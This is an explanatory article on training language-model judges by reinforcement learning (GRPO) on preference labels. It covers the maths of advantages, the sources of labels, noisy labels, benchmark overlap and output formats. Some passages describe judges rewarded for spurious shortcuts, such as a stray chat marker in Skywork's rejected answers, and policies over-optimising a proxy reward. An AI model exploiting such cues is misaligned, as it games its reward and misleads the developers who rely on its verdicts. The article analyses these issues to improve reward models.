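# Training language-model judges by reinforcement learning on correct verdicts

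## Background: judges, preference labels and reinforcement learning

A language-model judge is a language model that reads a prompt and one or more responses to it, writes some text, and ends with a verdict on which response is better or what score each one deserves. Developers use judges to compare models, to pick the best of several draft answers, and to supply rewards for training another model. Since early 2025, several groups have trained judges by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that received higher rewards. The training data record which response is better, and the judge receives its reward if its verdict agrees.

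### Why answers need a reward model

Training a language model by reinforcement learning requires a numerical score for each answer it writes. For some prompts a program can compute the score, by comparing a maths answer with the known one or by running code against a test suite. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model of January 2025 that prompted much of the work on judges. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) points out that this method needs training queries with checkable answers, and that checking is often intractable for general queries. For example, no program can decide whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* that outside maths and code, the criteria for a good answer are more varied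 and there is often no reference answer.

People can usually pick the better of two answers even when they cannot write down what makes an answer good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on this ability. Annotators label preference pairs by marking the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers then fit a reward model to those labels. The reward model scores new answers in place of the annotators, and the policy, the model that writes the answers, trains on those scores. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) presents the method as a tool for problems that are hard to specify. He warns that the reward signal is only a proxy for what people want, so a policy can over-optimise it.

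### Scalar reward models

The usual reward model writes nothing. Its builders take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token, and attach a small linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into one number, $r(x,y)$, for response $y$ to prompt $x$. They train it with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, which sets the probability that the chosen response $y_c$ beats the rejected response $y_r$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss on one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

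$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If both responses get the same score, the model gives the label a probability of one half and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the loss, so a score of 3.1 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

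Scalar reward models are fast and stronger than their simplicity suggests, but they have drawn several criticisms. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, call them opaque because they give no intermediate steps to justify a score. *Reward Reasoning Model* criticizes existing reward models for spending nearly the same computation on obvious cases as on hard ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues note that a scalar model returns the same score every time it is run on the same response, so sampling it several times and pooling the results doesn't help.

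### What changes when the model writes first

A judge keeps its next-token layer and produces text. In the simplest case, it has no training specific to judging. Lambert reproduces the prompt from MT-Bench, a well-known chat evaluation. The prompt contains instructions to compare two answers, explain the comparison briefly, ignore the answers' order and length, and end with a fixed code for A, B or a tie. A short program then extracts the verdict.

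A judge can use its reasoning trace, the text it writes before the verdict, to work through a comparison. Given two solutions to an algebra problem, it can solve the problem itself and see which solution agrees. It can also write more for a hard pair than for an easy one. Because sampling is random, repeated runs produce different traces and possibly different verdicts, so a majority vote provides information that a repeated scalar score does not. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), lists higher latency among the drawbacks of generative reward models. Judges that compare two responses are also prone to position bias, in which the verdict changes when the responses are swapped.

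Writing out their reasoning did not by itself make judges accurate. Lambert observes that generative reward models have tended to score lower than conventional ones on tests of reward models. Chen, Li and colleagues attribute this to reasoning that is often superficial and unhelpful to the verdict.

A judge could learn to reason well through supervised fine-tuning (training a model to reproduce given text) on examples of good judging. Such examples are scarce, but preference labels are plentiful.

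### Judging as a task with a checkable outcome

There is no answer key for whether an essay is good, but when one of two essays has been labelled "better", a judge's verdict on the pair can be checked against that label. This is the central idea behind this line of work, and it means that the methods used to train models to solve maths problems can be applied with little change. The prompt and the two responses become the problem, the label becomes the known answer, and the judge's reasoning is not prescribed.

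*RM-R1* formalises this with a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ in which each item consists of a prompt $x$, two responses $y_a$ and $y_b$, and a label $l$ for the better response. The judge generates a text $j$, token by token, that contains a predicted label $\hat{l}$. The goal of training is to maximise the share of cases in which $\hat{l}=l$. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the same conversion to maths problems and ordinary user requests, and so train one judge on both.

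The check establishes only that the judge's verdict agrees with the label. For a verifiable pair, where one response reached the known answer and the other did not, agreeing with the label is close to being correct. When the label records the taste of a person or another model, the judge learns that taste along with its errors. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a judge that reasons badly and then guesses is still rewarded half the time, whereas a guess at the answer to a maths problem is almost never rewarded.

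The training objective adds one term to the expected reward. With $\pi_\theta$ for the judge in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen copy of the model it started from, it is

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_a,y_b,l)\sim\mathcal{D},\; j\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(j,l)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$R$ is the correctness reward, high when the verdict in $j$ matches $l$ and low otherwise. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the judge's probabilities over text have moved from those of the starting model, and is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. A judge that learned to write an odd string of text that happened to raise its reward would be penalized, because that string is very unlikely under the starting model.

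Researchers differ in how much they rely on the KL term. Liu, Wang and colleagues raised its coefficient when training their judge, and used it instead of a separate formatting reward to keep the output in the required form and to prevent severe biases. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which deals with maths problems solved using software tools, omits the term altogether.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

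A judgment may run to a thousand tokens but receives a single reward at the end. To learn from that reward, the algorithm must compare it with the reward expected for that pair. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second network of about the same size to estimate the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, replaces that network's estimate with the average reward of a group of outputs sampled for the same input. All five of the early judge systems use GRPO.

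For one preference pair, the judge writes $G$ separate judgments $o_1,\dots,o_G$, which earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. Each judgment then gets an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of judgment $i$ receives the same $A_i$. The update makes the tokens of a judgment with a positive advantage more likely and those of a judgment with a negative one less likely. In full, GRPO gives token $t$ of judgment $i$ the value

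$$u_{i,t} = \min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

It averages these values over the tokens of each judgment, then over the $G$ judgments in the group, then over the pairs in the dataset, and maximises the result. Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current judge divided by its probability when the judge wrote it. Clipping keeps updates from overshooting. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token in a good judgment contributes no further gradient once it is 1.2 times as likely as when the judge wrote it. Averaging within each judgment first gives every judgment equal weight whatever its length, so each token in a long wrong judgment is penalised less than each token in a short one.

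Suppose the judge writes 8 judgments on one pair and 6 reach the right verdict. With a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.75\times0.25}=0.433$. Each correct judgment gets an advantage of $0.25/0.433=+0.58$ and each wrong one gets $-0.75/0.433=-1.73$. The eight advantages sum to zero, and training uses them to make the correct judgments more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a larger weight on each wrong one.

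If the rewards are instead +1 for a correct judgment and −1 for a wrong one, the mean becomes 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.866. A correct judgment gets $0.5/0.866=+0.58$ and a wrong one $-1.5/0.866=-1.73$, exactly as before. In general, if every reward $r$ in a group becomes $ar+b$ with $a$ positive, the mean becomes $a$ times the old mean plus $b$, and the standard deviation becomes $a$ times the old one; $b$ cancels in the subtraction and $a$ in the division. GRPO also keeps the KL penalty out of the reward and subtracts it separately, so rescaling the rewards does not alter the balance between reward and penalty. Several of the judge papers use +1 and −1 while *J1* uses 1 and 0, but the two schemes are equivalent under this formula. With three or more reward levels, the choice of values can matter, because the relative spacing between the levels survives the normalisation.

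With two reward levels the advantages depend only on how many of the judgments are right:

| Correct verdicts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct judgment | Advantage of a wrong judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

The update gives more weight to each judgment with the rarer outcome. If seven judgments are wrong and one is correct, the correct one counts much more than any of the wrong ones.

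In the top and bottom rows, where the eight verdicts are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage has a numerator of zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. (The constant makes the invariance to scale very slightly inexact.) The judge learns nothing about judging from such a group, and only the KL term still affects it. Computation spent on a pair that the judge always gets right is therefore wasted, and such pairs become more common as training succeeds. Even a judge that is right 95% of the time on a pair will give eight correct verdicts in about two groups out of three. Pure guessing between two verdicts would give eight wrong ones only once in 256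 tries, so an all-wrong group usually points to a judge that is confidently mistaken or to a bad label.

Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on pairs where nearly all the verdicts agree, relative to pairs where they split evenly. In a group of eight with seven right, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 66% of the total for an even split; without the division the figure would be 44%. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division for this reason. Lambert is not sure that this is an improvement, since a hard problem that only one sample in many gets right may be exactly the kind worth learning from. Under Dr. GRPO, the choice between rewards of 1/0 and +1/−1 does matter, because the second doubles every advantage.

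### From prompted judges to trained ones

The first language-model judges, such as the one in MT-Bench, were ordinary models given a prompt. Fine-tuned judges such as PandaLM and JudgeLM followed. According to *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), developers usually trained these on crowdsourced preferences or on judgments copied from a stronger model such as GPT-4, and the training data seldom contained response pairs hard enough to improve the judge's reasoning.

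Two later methods trained the judge on its own judgments, using labels to sort the good from the bad. In rejection sampling, the judge produces many judgments, and researchers discard those with the wrong verdict and fine-tune the judge on the rest. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also learns from the bad judgments. It takes a better and a worse judgment of the same pair of responses and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. EvalPlanner, trained with two rounds of DPO, was the strongest judge of this kind when Whitehouse and colleagues began, and they trained J1 on its data to compare the methods directly. Rejection sampling and DPO learn from a batch of judgments written by an earlier version of the judge, whereas GRPO keeps sampling new judgments as the judge changes, so it corrects the judge's current mistakes.

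Five systems then appeared within about two months.

- DeepSeek-GRM (April 2025), from Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, is a 27-billion-parameter judge that writes its own principles for each query, criticises the responses in their light, and scores each response from 1 to 10.
- JudgeLRM (April 2025) consists of judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which Chen, Hu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning alone and present as the first small judges trained that way.
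- RM-R1 (May 2025) sorts each prompt into chat or reasoning, then writes a rubric (a list of criteria) for chat or its own solution for reasoning before it compares the answers.
- J1 (May 2025), from Meta, trains judges of 8 and 70 billion parameters on 22,000 synthetic pairs, with each pair shown in both orders.
- The Reward Reasoning Model (May 2025) starts from models that already reason at length and learns from about 420,000 pairs, without any example traces of judging.

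*Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* reported in January 2026 that researchers had extended the approach to images and text together, but had only begun to apply it to agents, which are models that act through many steps.

### What the benchmarks measure

Five benchmarks recur in this literature. Each of them measures static accuracy, meaning agreement with labels on a fixed set of responses.

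- RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs in four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) and tests whether a judge prefers the response marked as chosen.
- RM-Bench, with about 4,000 samples, tests whether a judge notices small differences in content and resists differences in style.
- RMB covers a wide range of finely divided real-world scenarios and also tests whether a judge can find the best of several responses.
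- PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) aims to predict how well a reward model would serve in training, from 10,200 human preference pairs and 12,700 pairs in which a check on maths, knowledge, code or instruction-following decides the label.
- JudgeBench has 350 pairs in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, each with one objectively correct and one subtly wrong response by the same model.

The benchmark scores are not all on the same scale. On PPE, RewardBench and RM-Bench, Whitehouse and colleagues follow the custom of showing each pair of responses in a single random order, so random guessing would score 50%. For JudgeBench they report position-consistent accuracy, which counts a pair only if the judge gets it right in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

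## Building the training pairs

Prompts are plentiful and a language model can write thousands of responses, so most of the cost and risk in a judge's training data comes from the labels. Researchers get labels from people, a stronger model, a check against a known answer, or records of what people have already done. They can also make one response in a pair worse on purpose, which gives them a label for free.

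### Where the labels come from

Human labels come closest to what developers want a judge to predict. RM-R1 takes 7,221 of its training pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset rated by human annotators. But human labels are expensive, which is why Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 without them. Human evaluation can also be noisy, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. PPE gives a rough idea of the noise. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with 76.5% of PPE's checked labels but only 68.0% of its human labels, which come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers. Some of that gap is probably due to taste, since two voters can reasonably pick different answers and no judge can agree with both.

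A stronger model can label pairs on any topic for a small fee. GPT-4 labelled all 100,000 of JudgeLRM's training pairs. *Reward Reasoning Model* built part of its data from 80,000 queries in Tülu 3, an open collection of training prompts. A 1.5-billion-parameter model answered each query twice, and GPT-4o picked the better answer. The quality of such labels varies. For DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues relabelled part of UltraFeedback, a large public set of AI-labelled responses, because they found its labels poor.

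A trained judge can still be more accurate than the model that labelled its training data. On PandaLM, a test set with human labels, Chen and colleagues list GPT-4's agreement with people as 66.5%, while the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLRM, trained only on GPT-4's labels, reached 78.3%. The comparison is loose because the GPT-4 figure comes from an earlier paper, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with no judge training already beat it with 68.5%.

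A program can label the answers to any question whose correct answer is known. *Reward Reasoning Model* describes the usual procedure. Small reasoning models answer each question several times, a rule-based checker marks the answers, and a right answer and a wrong one to the same question become a verifiable pair. This procedure yielded about 180,000 pairs. Liu and colleagues did the same with MATH, a set of competition problems, and also trained DeepSeek-GRM to score single answers, with a target of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. These labels are easy to produce and almost always right about the final answer. They don't assess the working, so a solution that reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out is still labelled the better response.

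The fourth source is existing records of human behaviour. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million preprints posted up to 2024. Each pair contains two papers from the same field and period, and the paper with significantly more citations is labelled as preferred. Their model, Scientific Judge, reads only titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning, and receives a reward of 1 if it picks the more cited paper.

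These labels depend on what thousands of researchers did afterwards, so no annotator could produce them. They also measure quality only indirectly. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers gather few citations at first and that citations have their own biases. A judge could do well by recognising famous laboratories or fashionable topics. To test this, Tong and colleagues built 541 pairs matched by author and institution and 245 matched by topic. On these pairs, the two main models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, still gained 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points from training, so fame and fashion don't explain all of the improvement.

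### How J1 made 22,000 pairs

Whitehouse and colleagues reused EvalPlanner's training set for J1. The set contains 17,000 pairs for ordinary requests and 5,000 for maths, and the two kinds were built by different methods.

The ordinary requests come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Suppose a user writes, "Write a short email asking my landlord to fix the kitchen tap." A language model first distorts the instruction, perhaps into "Write a short email telling my landlord that I have fixed the kitchen tap," and then answers the distorted version. This produces a polite, fluent email that doesn't ask for anything. That email becomes the worse response in the pair, and an answer to the original instruction becomes the better one. The judge sees both emails and the original instruction, but not the distorted one, and receives a reward for choosing the email that asks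 for the repair.

For the maths pairs, a model samples several solutions to a problem from MATH. If the problem asks how many positive divisors 72 has, one solution might factor 72 as $2^3\times3^2$, add one to each exponent and multiply the results to get $4\times3=12$. Another might factor it correctly but multiply the exponents themselves to get $3\times2=6$. The known answer is 12, so the second solution becomes the worse response. To judge the pair reliably, the judge has to work out the answer or find the mistake.

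The maths labels are highly reliable. The WildChat labels depend on the assumption that an answer to a distorted instruction is worse than an answer to the real one. If the distortion is slight, the "worse" email may be just as good or even better written, which makes the label wrong. The method is attractive because both responses can be competently written, so the judge can't identify the bad one by looking for clumsy prose.

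### The recipes compared

| Judge | Training data | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| J1 | 22K pairs: 17K from WildChat, 5K from MATH | Distorted instructions; known answers |
| RM-R1 | 72K pairs: 54K from a cleaned Skywork set, 8K code, 10K maths | Varies by dataset; inserted bugs for code |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 1,250K examples for fine-tuning, then 237K for reinforcement learning | Public and internal preference sets, partly relabelled; known answers |
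| JudgeLRM | 100K pairs from JudgeLM | GPT-4 |
| Reward Reasoning Model | 420K pairs: 80K Skywork, 80K Tülu 3, 80K new answers to Tülu 3 prompts, 180K checked | Existing labels; GPT-4o; rule-based checker |
| Scientific Judge | 720K pairs of papers | Citation counts |

Three of the six judges use Skywork, short here for the Skywork Reward Preference set, a compilation of about 80,000 pairs on chat, safety, maths and code. RM-R1's code pairs were made by prompting a model to plant bugs in working programs, so the label is known from how each pair was made, as it is for J1's distorted instructions. RM-R1's maths pairs are from Math-DPO-10K, a public set that compares single steps of solutions. About two-thirds of RM-R1's data concerns reasoning, a quarter chat, and the rest safety.

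The dataset sizes in the table are only loosely comparable. Whitehouse and colleagues credit their synthetic pairs with beating DeepSeek-GRM on a small fraction of its data, 69.6% against 62.2% on PPE. But 1,070K of DeepSeek's fine-tuning examples are general instruction data, which DeepSeek needed because it started from a raw pretrained model. J1 started from Llama models that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 65.8% on PPE before any judge training, already above DeepSeek-GRM, while the 8-billion-parameter J1 reached only 59.8%. Because the systems differ in data, model size and starting point, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the pairs' quality.

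The Reward Reasoning Model's mixture also differs from its raw counts. The 32-billion-parameter version trains on Skywork, Tülu 3, the GPT-4o-labelled pairs and the checked pairs in the ratio 5:1:1:1. Skywork is 19% of the collection but five-eighths of the training samples, and training draws each Skywork pair about eleven times as often as each checked pair. The 7-billion-parameter version trains on none of the checked pairs. It still judged 88.0% of PPE's maths pairs correctly, presumably because it began as a reasoning model that was good at maths and because Skywork also contains maths.

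More data helped where researchers measured its effect directly. Tong and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of training pairs raised Scientific Judge's accuracy by about the same amount. By the end of training, the 30-billion-parameter judge's accuracy had risen from 69.7% to 82.7%, counting a pair as correct only if the judge got it right in both orders.

### Choosing pairs by difficulty

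GRPO provides no signal about how to judge when every sampled judgment of a pair earns the same reward. This was especially likely in training DeepSeek-GRM, because Liu and colleagues sampled only four judgments per item. A judge with a 90% chance of judging a pair correctly will get all four judgments right 66% of the time.

They therefore discarded easy items before reinforcement learning. They ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, a smaller model than the judge in training, three times on each item and removed the items it got right every time. If that model is right with probability $p$ on each run, an item survives with probability $1-p^3$. An item it nearly always gets right ($p=0.99$) survives 3% of the time, one at $p=0.9$ survives 27% of the time, and one it guesses at random ($p=0.5$) survives 88% of the time. So the filter removes most of the easy material but also some useful pairs. However,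 it measures difficulty for the smaller model, so some of the remaining items will be easy for a 27-billion-parameter judge.

The method used to build the Reward Reasoning Model's checked pairs also selects by difficulty, but of a different kind. A question that the small models always or never solve can't produce a pair with one right and one wrong answer, so the remaining questions are hard for a small model to solve. A much larger judge may find those pairs easy, since it can solve the problem and compare answers.

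Filtering out easy pairs raises the share of wrong labels. A competent model rarely agrees with the wrong label on an easy pair, so the filter usually keeps that pair. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs are mislabelled, and the filtering model picks the truly better response 95% of the time on half of the pairs and 60% of the time on the other half. If the filter drops every pair on which the model agrees with the label in all three runs, about 417 correctly labelled pairs and 97 mislabelled ones remain. The share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 19%. A second filter that drops pairs on which a strong model always disagrees with the label would remove many of the mislabelled pairs, but it would also remove the hardest correctly labelled ones.

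### What a wrong label does

In supervised training a wrong label is one bad example among many. When the label is the reward, it changes the sign of the lesson. With rewards of 1 and 0, flipping the label turns each reward $r$ in the group into $1-r$. The mean $m$ becomes $1-m$ and the standard deviation $s$ stays the same, so each advantage becomes

$$\frac{(1-r)-(1-m)}{s} = -\frac{r-m}{s}$$

Leaving aside clipping and the KL term, a mislabelled pair produces an update equal in size and opposite in direction to the one it would produce with the right label. If seven of the judge's eight judgments on a mislabelled pair are in fact correct, the one mistaken judgment gets an advantage of +2.65 and becomes more likely.

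If a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the average update is $1-2\varepsilon$ times what it would be with clean labels. The judge learns at 80% of the clean rate when 10% of the labels are wrong, and at 50% when 25% are wrong. The average update points in the right direction as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, so random errors mostly slow learning, and more data can make up for them.

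Systematic labelling errors are worse than random ones. Suppose a labelling model picks the long answer 70% of the time when the long answer is bad and the short one is good. On those pairs $\varepsilon$ is 0.7, and the average push is $-0.4$ times what it would be with clean labels. The judge therefore learns to prefer the longer answer on such pairs, and it learns this faster with more data of the same kind.

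It is hard to know how many labels are doubtful in practice, but RM-R1 (Chen et al.) gives a rough indication. It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge the pairs set aside for the warm start, and about 25% of Claude's judgments contradicted the label, mostly on harder chat prompts. RM-R1 treated all of these as Claude's errors and had another model, o3, write reasoning in support of the label. Some surely were errors, but others may have reflected bad labels or matters of taste, and in those cases the judge learned to defend a wrong or debatable verdict.

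The closest measurement of how reward errors affect training comes from work on policies rather than judges. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, using various grading models to check answers against a rubric and assign rewards. They measured how often each grader agreed with three frontier models, then had those three models score the trained policies. Closer agreement did not reliably produce a better policy. On the medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.46 after training with Grok 4.20 as the grader and 0.37 after training with GPT oss 20B, although GPT oss 20B agreed more closely with the frontier models. But training with a very weak grader, LFM2 24B, left the smallest policy well below where it had started.

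That is probably only mild encouragement for judge training. A rubric reward adds up many small verdicts, so some of the errors cancel. A judge's reward for a pair depends on one label, so an error in that label can be offset only by other pairs.

### Learning how the bad answers were made

Even with correct labels, a judge can learn the wrong criteria, because the training rewards any reasoning that ends in the right verdict, including reasoning based on an incidental feature that the worse responses share.

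Chen and colleagues found that in the part of the Skywork set taken from a source called magpie_ultra, every rejected response contained a stray formatting marker, of the kind that opens a turn in a chat, and no accepted response did. The rejected responses also tended to run over several turns, while the accepted ones had a single turn. This part made up about 30% of the set and covered mainly maths and code. A judge that looked for the marker, and guessed when there was none, would be right on 65% of Skywork pairs without assessing any of the answers. RM-R1's training data excludes this part. The Reward Reasoning Model's recipe lists about 80,000 Skywork pairs, the full size of the set, so it probably includes the flawed part.

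In all 17,000 of J1's WildChat pairs, the worse response answers a distorted version of the instruction. A judge can therefore pick the better response by checking which one fits the original instruction, without learning to choose between two responses that both fit. The benchmark results seem consistent with this. The 70-billion-parameter J1 improved most over its starting model on FollowBenchEval, which tests whether a judge notices when a response breaks a constraint in the request. Its score there rose from 52.2% to 69.3%. It improved least on PPE's human preferences, from 65.9% to 66.3%, and the smaller J1 also improved least there.

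Another possible explanation for that last figure is that a 70-billion-parameter model had little room to improve, since even DeepSeek-R1 scored only 68.0% on the human preferences. The small J1 had more room and gained 3.9 points, which suggests that models do learn something about what people like from the synthetic pairs, though less than they learn about following instructions.

One defence is to have the same model write both responses, as in the Reward Reasoning Model's GPT-4o-labelled pairs, so that the judge can't pick the winner by recognising the better author. *Reward Reasoning Model* also describes stripping the intermediate thinking from every response before training, since it too could contain giveaways. RM-R1 uses code pairs from which comments pointing out the planted bugs were deleted. Both RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM include OffsetBias, a set designed to counter superficial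 preferences, such as one for long answers. All of these defences remove cues that someone has thought of. The marker in Skywork got through an elaborate filtering process because nobody was looking for it.

### Overlap with the benchmarks

Training pairs and benchmarks often draw on the same few public sources, which can inflate a judge's score. In their RewardBench results, Chen and colleagues appear to flag three Skywork models as possibly contaminated, meaning that their training data may have included test material. RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM both used a later version of the Skywork dataset, and RM-R1 removed much of the maths and code from it, so the same concern doesn't necessarily apply to them.

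MATH is the dataset that most often appears in both the training data and the benchmarks. DeepSeek-GRM learned from the MATH training set, and Liu and colleagues note that RewardBench's reasoning category consists mainly of MATH problems. J1 trained on 5,000 MATH prompts, and MATH is one of the five subjects in PPE's checked half. The larger J1 improved by 12.9 points on MATH and by no more than 6.9 on any of the other four subjects. The smaller J1, trained on the same data, gained 7.1 points on MATH and 9.3 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. If the judges were simply remembering problems, MATH should stand out at both sizes. The larger model's gain more likely comes from practice at checking competition maths, but its MATH score is still weaker evidence than its other scores of how well it would judge new kinds of question.

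JudgeLRM takes its training pairs and one of its two test sets from JudgeLM, and GPT-4 labelled both. The test pairs are new to the judge, but a high score on them shows only that it has learned to reproduce GPT-4's judgments, including any biases in them. The other test set, PandaLM, has human labels, so it is a better measure of the judge's quality.

The best protection is to test on material that didn't exist at training time. Tong and colleagues trained on papers from before 2025 and tested on 904 pairs from 2025. The 4-billion-parameter judge's score rose from 64.7% to 80.9%, and the 30-billion-parameter judge's from 71.7% to 83.1%. The gains persisted when they tested only on papers published after the underlying language model's release, which could not have been in its training data in any form.

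## Comparing two answers or scoring each one

A preference label records which of two responses is better. A judge trained on these labels can either pick the better response or give each one a score, in which case the training program can check whether the preferred response scored higher. The choice of format affects what kinds of mistakes the judge makes and how many times a developer has to run it to rank a set of answers.

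### The output formats

In the simplest format, the judge picks the better of two responses. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, the judge reads a prompt and two responses, reasons about them, and ends by naming Assistant 1 or Assistant 2. Its instructions don't allow ties. J1's main version also ends by choosing between two responses.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained another version of J1 that reads the same pair but gives each response a score from 0 to 10, with up to one decimal place. The response with the higher score wins, and the judge is rewarded if that matches the label. A third version writes both scores and then a verdict, and only the verdict counts towards the reward. At 8 billion parameters, the three versions were almost equally accurate on PPE Correctness, the half of PPE whose labels come from a check: 59.2% of pairs with a verdict alone, 59.7% with scores alone and 59.3% with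 both. Scoring did not reduce accuracy there, and it shows how strongly the judge prefers one response.

A pointwise judge reads one response at a time. The prompt for pointwise J1 states that the judge will see several responses to the same request, but only one per run. The judge has to work out what an ideal answer would look like, compare the response with it, and finish with a score from 0 to 10. The order of the responses can't affect the scores, because the judge never sees them together.

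DeepSeek-GRM reads any number of responses in one prompt, writes one critique, and gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues call this pointwise because every response gets its own score. But a score can still depend on the other responses in the prompt and on their order, so Liu and colleagues shuffle the responses to counter the effect of order. When there are two or more responses, the training reward is +1 if the best response scores higher than every other and −1 otherwise. A tie for first place therefore earns −1, and the ranking of the remaining responses doesn't affect the reward.

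DeepSeek-GRM was about as accurate when it read a whole list of responses at once as when it compared them in pairs. On the parts of RMB that ask for the best of several responses, it found the most helpful one 62.3% of the time from the full list and 62.1% of the time when it compared the best response with each of the others in turn. For harmlessness, the figures were 57.0% and 57.5%. DeepSeek-GRM can also score a single response. On ReaLMistake, which tests how well a judge spots errors in single responses, it scored 72.2, compared with 50 for random scoring and 65.8 for an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size and family.

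### Training a scorer from pairs alone

Scores are harder to label than preferences. Two annotators who agree that one email is better than another may still disagree about whether it deserves a 6 or an 8. Whitehouse and colleagues avoided the problem by training pointwise J1 on the same 22,000 pairs as the pairwise versions, with no target scores.

The training program splits each pair into two inputs, which the judge scores in separate runs. In the example of the two emails to a landlord about a kitchen tap, the judge gives 8.0 to the email asking for a repair and 6.5 to the one announcing that the tenant has already done it. The program then compares the two scores. Their order matches the label, so it gives both runs a reward of 1. If the order were reversed, both would get 0.

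The reward depends only on which response scores higher, so scores of 3.1 and 3.0 would have earned the same reward as 8.0 and 6.5. Training therefore doesn't fix what a 7 means or make a 7 for an email comparable with a 7 for a maths solution. The judge does have to apply a consistent standard to different responses to the same prompt, because it scores each in a separate run without access to the other's score.

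This arrangement makes the reward noisy, because each run's reward depends partly on another run it can't influence. J1 samples five judgments per input. Suppose the better email gets 8, 8, 7, 9 and 6, the worse one gets 6, 9, 7, 5 and 4, and the program matches the runs in that order and gives nothing for a tie. The better email's runs then earn 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Of the two runs that scored it 8, only one earned a reward, while the run that scored it 6 also earned one. Over many pairs the noise averages out, because a high score for a good response beats more of the scores it could be matched with than a low score does.

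Pointwise J1 also generates fewer tokens per judgment, 300 to 400 compared with about 500 for the pairwise versions, since it has no second response to compare. Its scores for the better and worse responses are closer together than those from the version that scores both at once. Whitehouse and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to how hard it is to learn fine distinctions from one response at a time.

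### Flips and ties

A pairwise judge can change its verdict when the two responses swap places, while a pointwise judge avoids this problem but can give both responses the same score. Whitehouse and colleagues report both failures in one column, as cases where the judge fails to settle on a winner. The table gives their results for PPE Correctness, in percent. The "wrong" column is 100 minus the sum of the two columns before it. The last column is accuracy, averaged over the two orders for a pairwise judge and calculated with each tie as half right for a pointwise judge.

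| Judge | Right in both orders | Flip or tie | Wrong | Single-order accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, pairwise, no judge training | 30.2 | 44.1 | 25.7 | 54.4 |
| J1 8B, pairwise, one random order per pair | 38.3 | 36.7 | 25.0 | 58.0 |
| J1 8B, pairwise, both orders | 39.1 | 36.8 | 24.1 | 58.8 |
| J1 8B, pairwise, consistency reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 27.4 | 58.3 |
| Llama 8B, pointwise, no judge training | 42.9 | 25.1 | 32.0 | 55.5 |
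| J1 8B, pointwise | 53.8 | 9.4 | 36.8 | 58.5 |
| J1 70B, pairwise, both orders | 61.2 | 21.9 | 16.9 | 72.6 |
| J1 70B, pointwise | 65.0 | 13.7 | 21.3 | 71.9 |

Training the 8-billion-parameter judge on every pair in both orders barely changed its position bias on this test. It changed its verdict on 36.8% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, the same share as when it was trained on a single random order.

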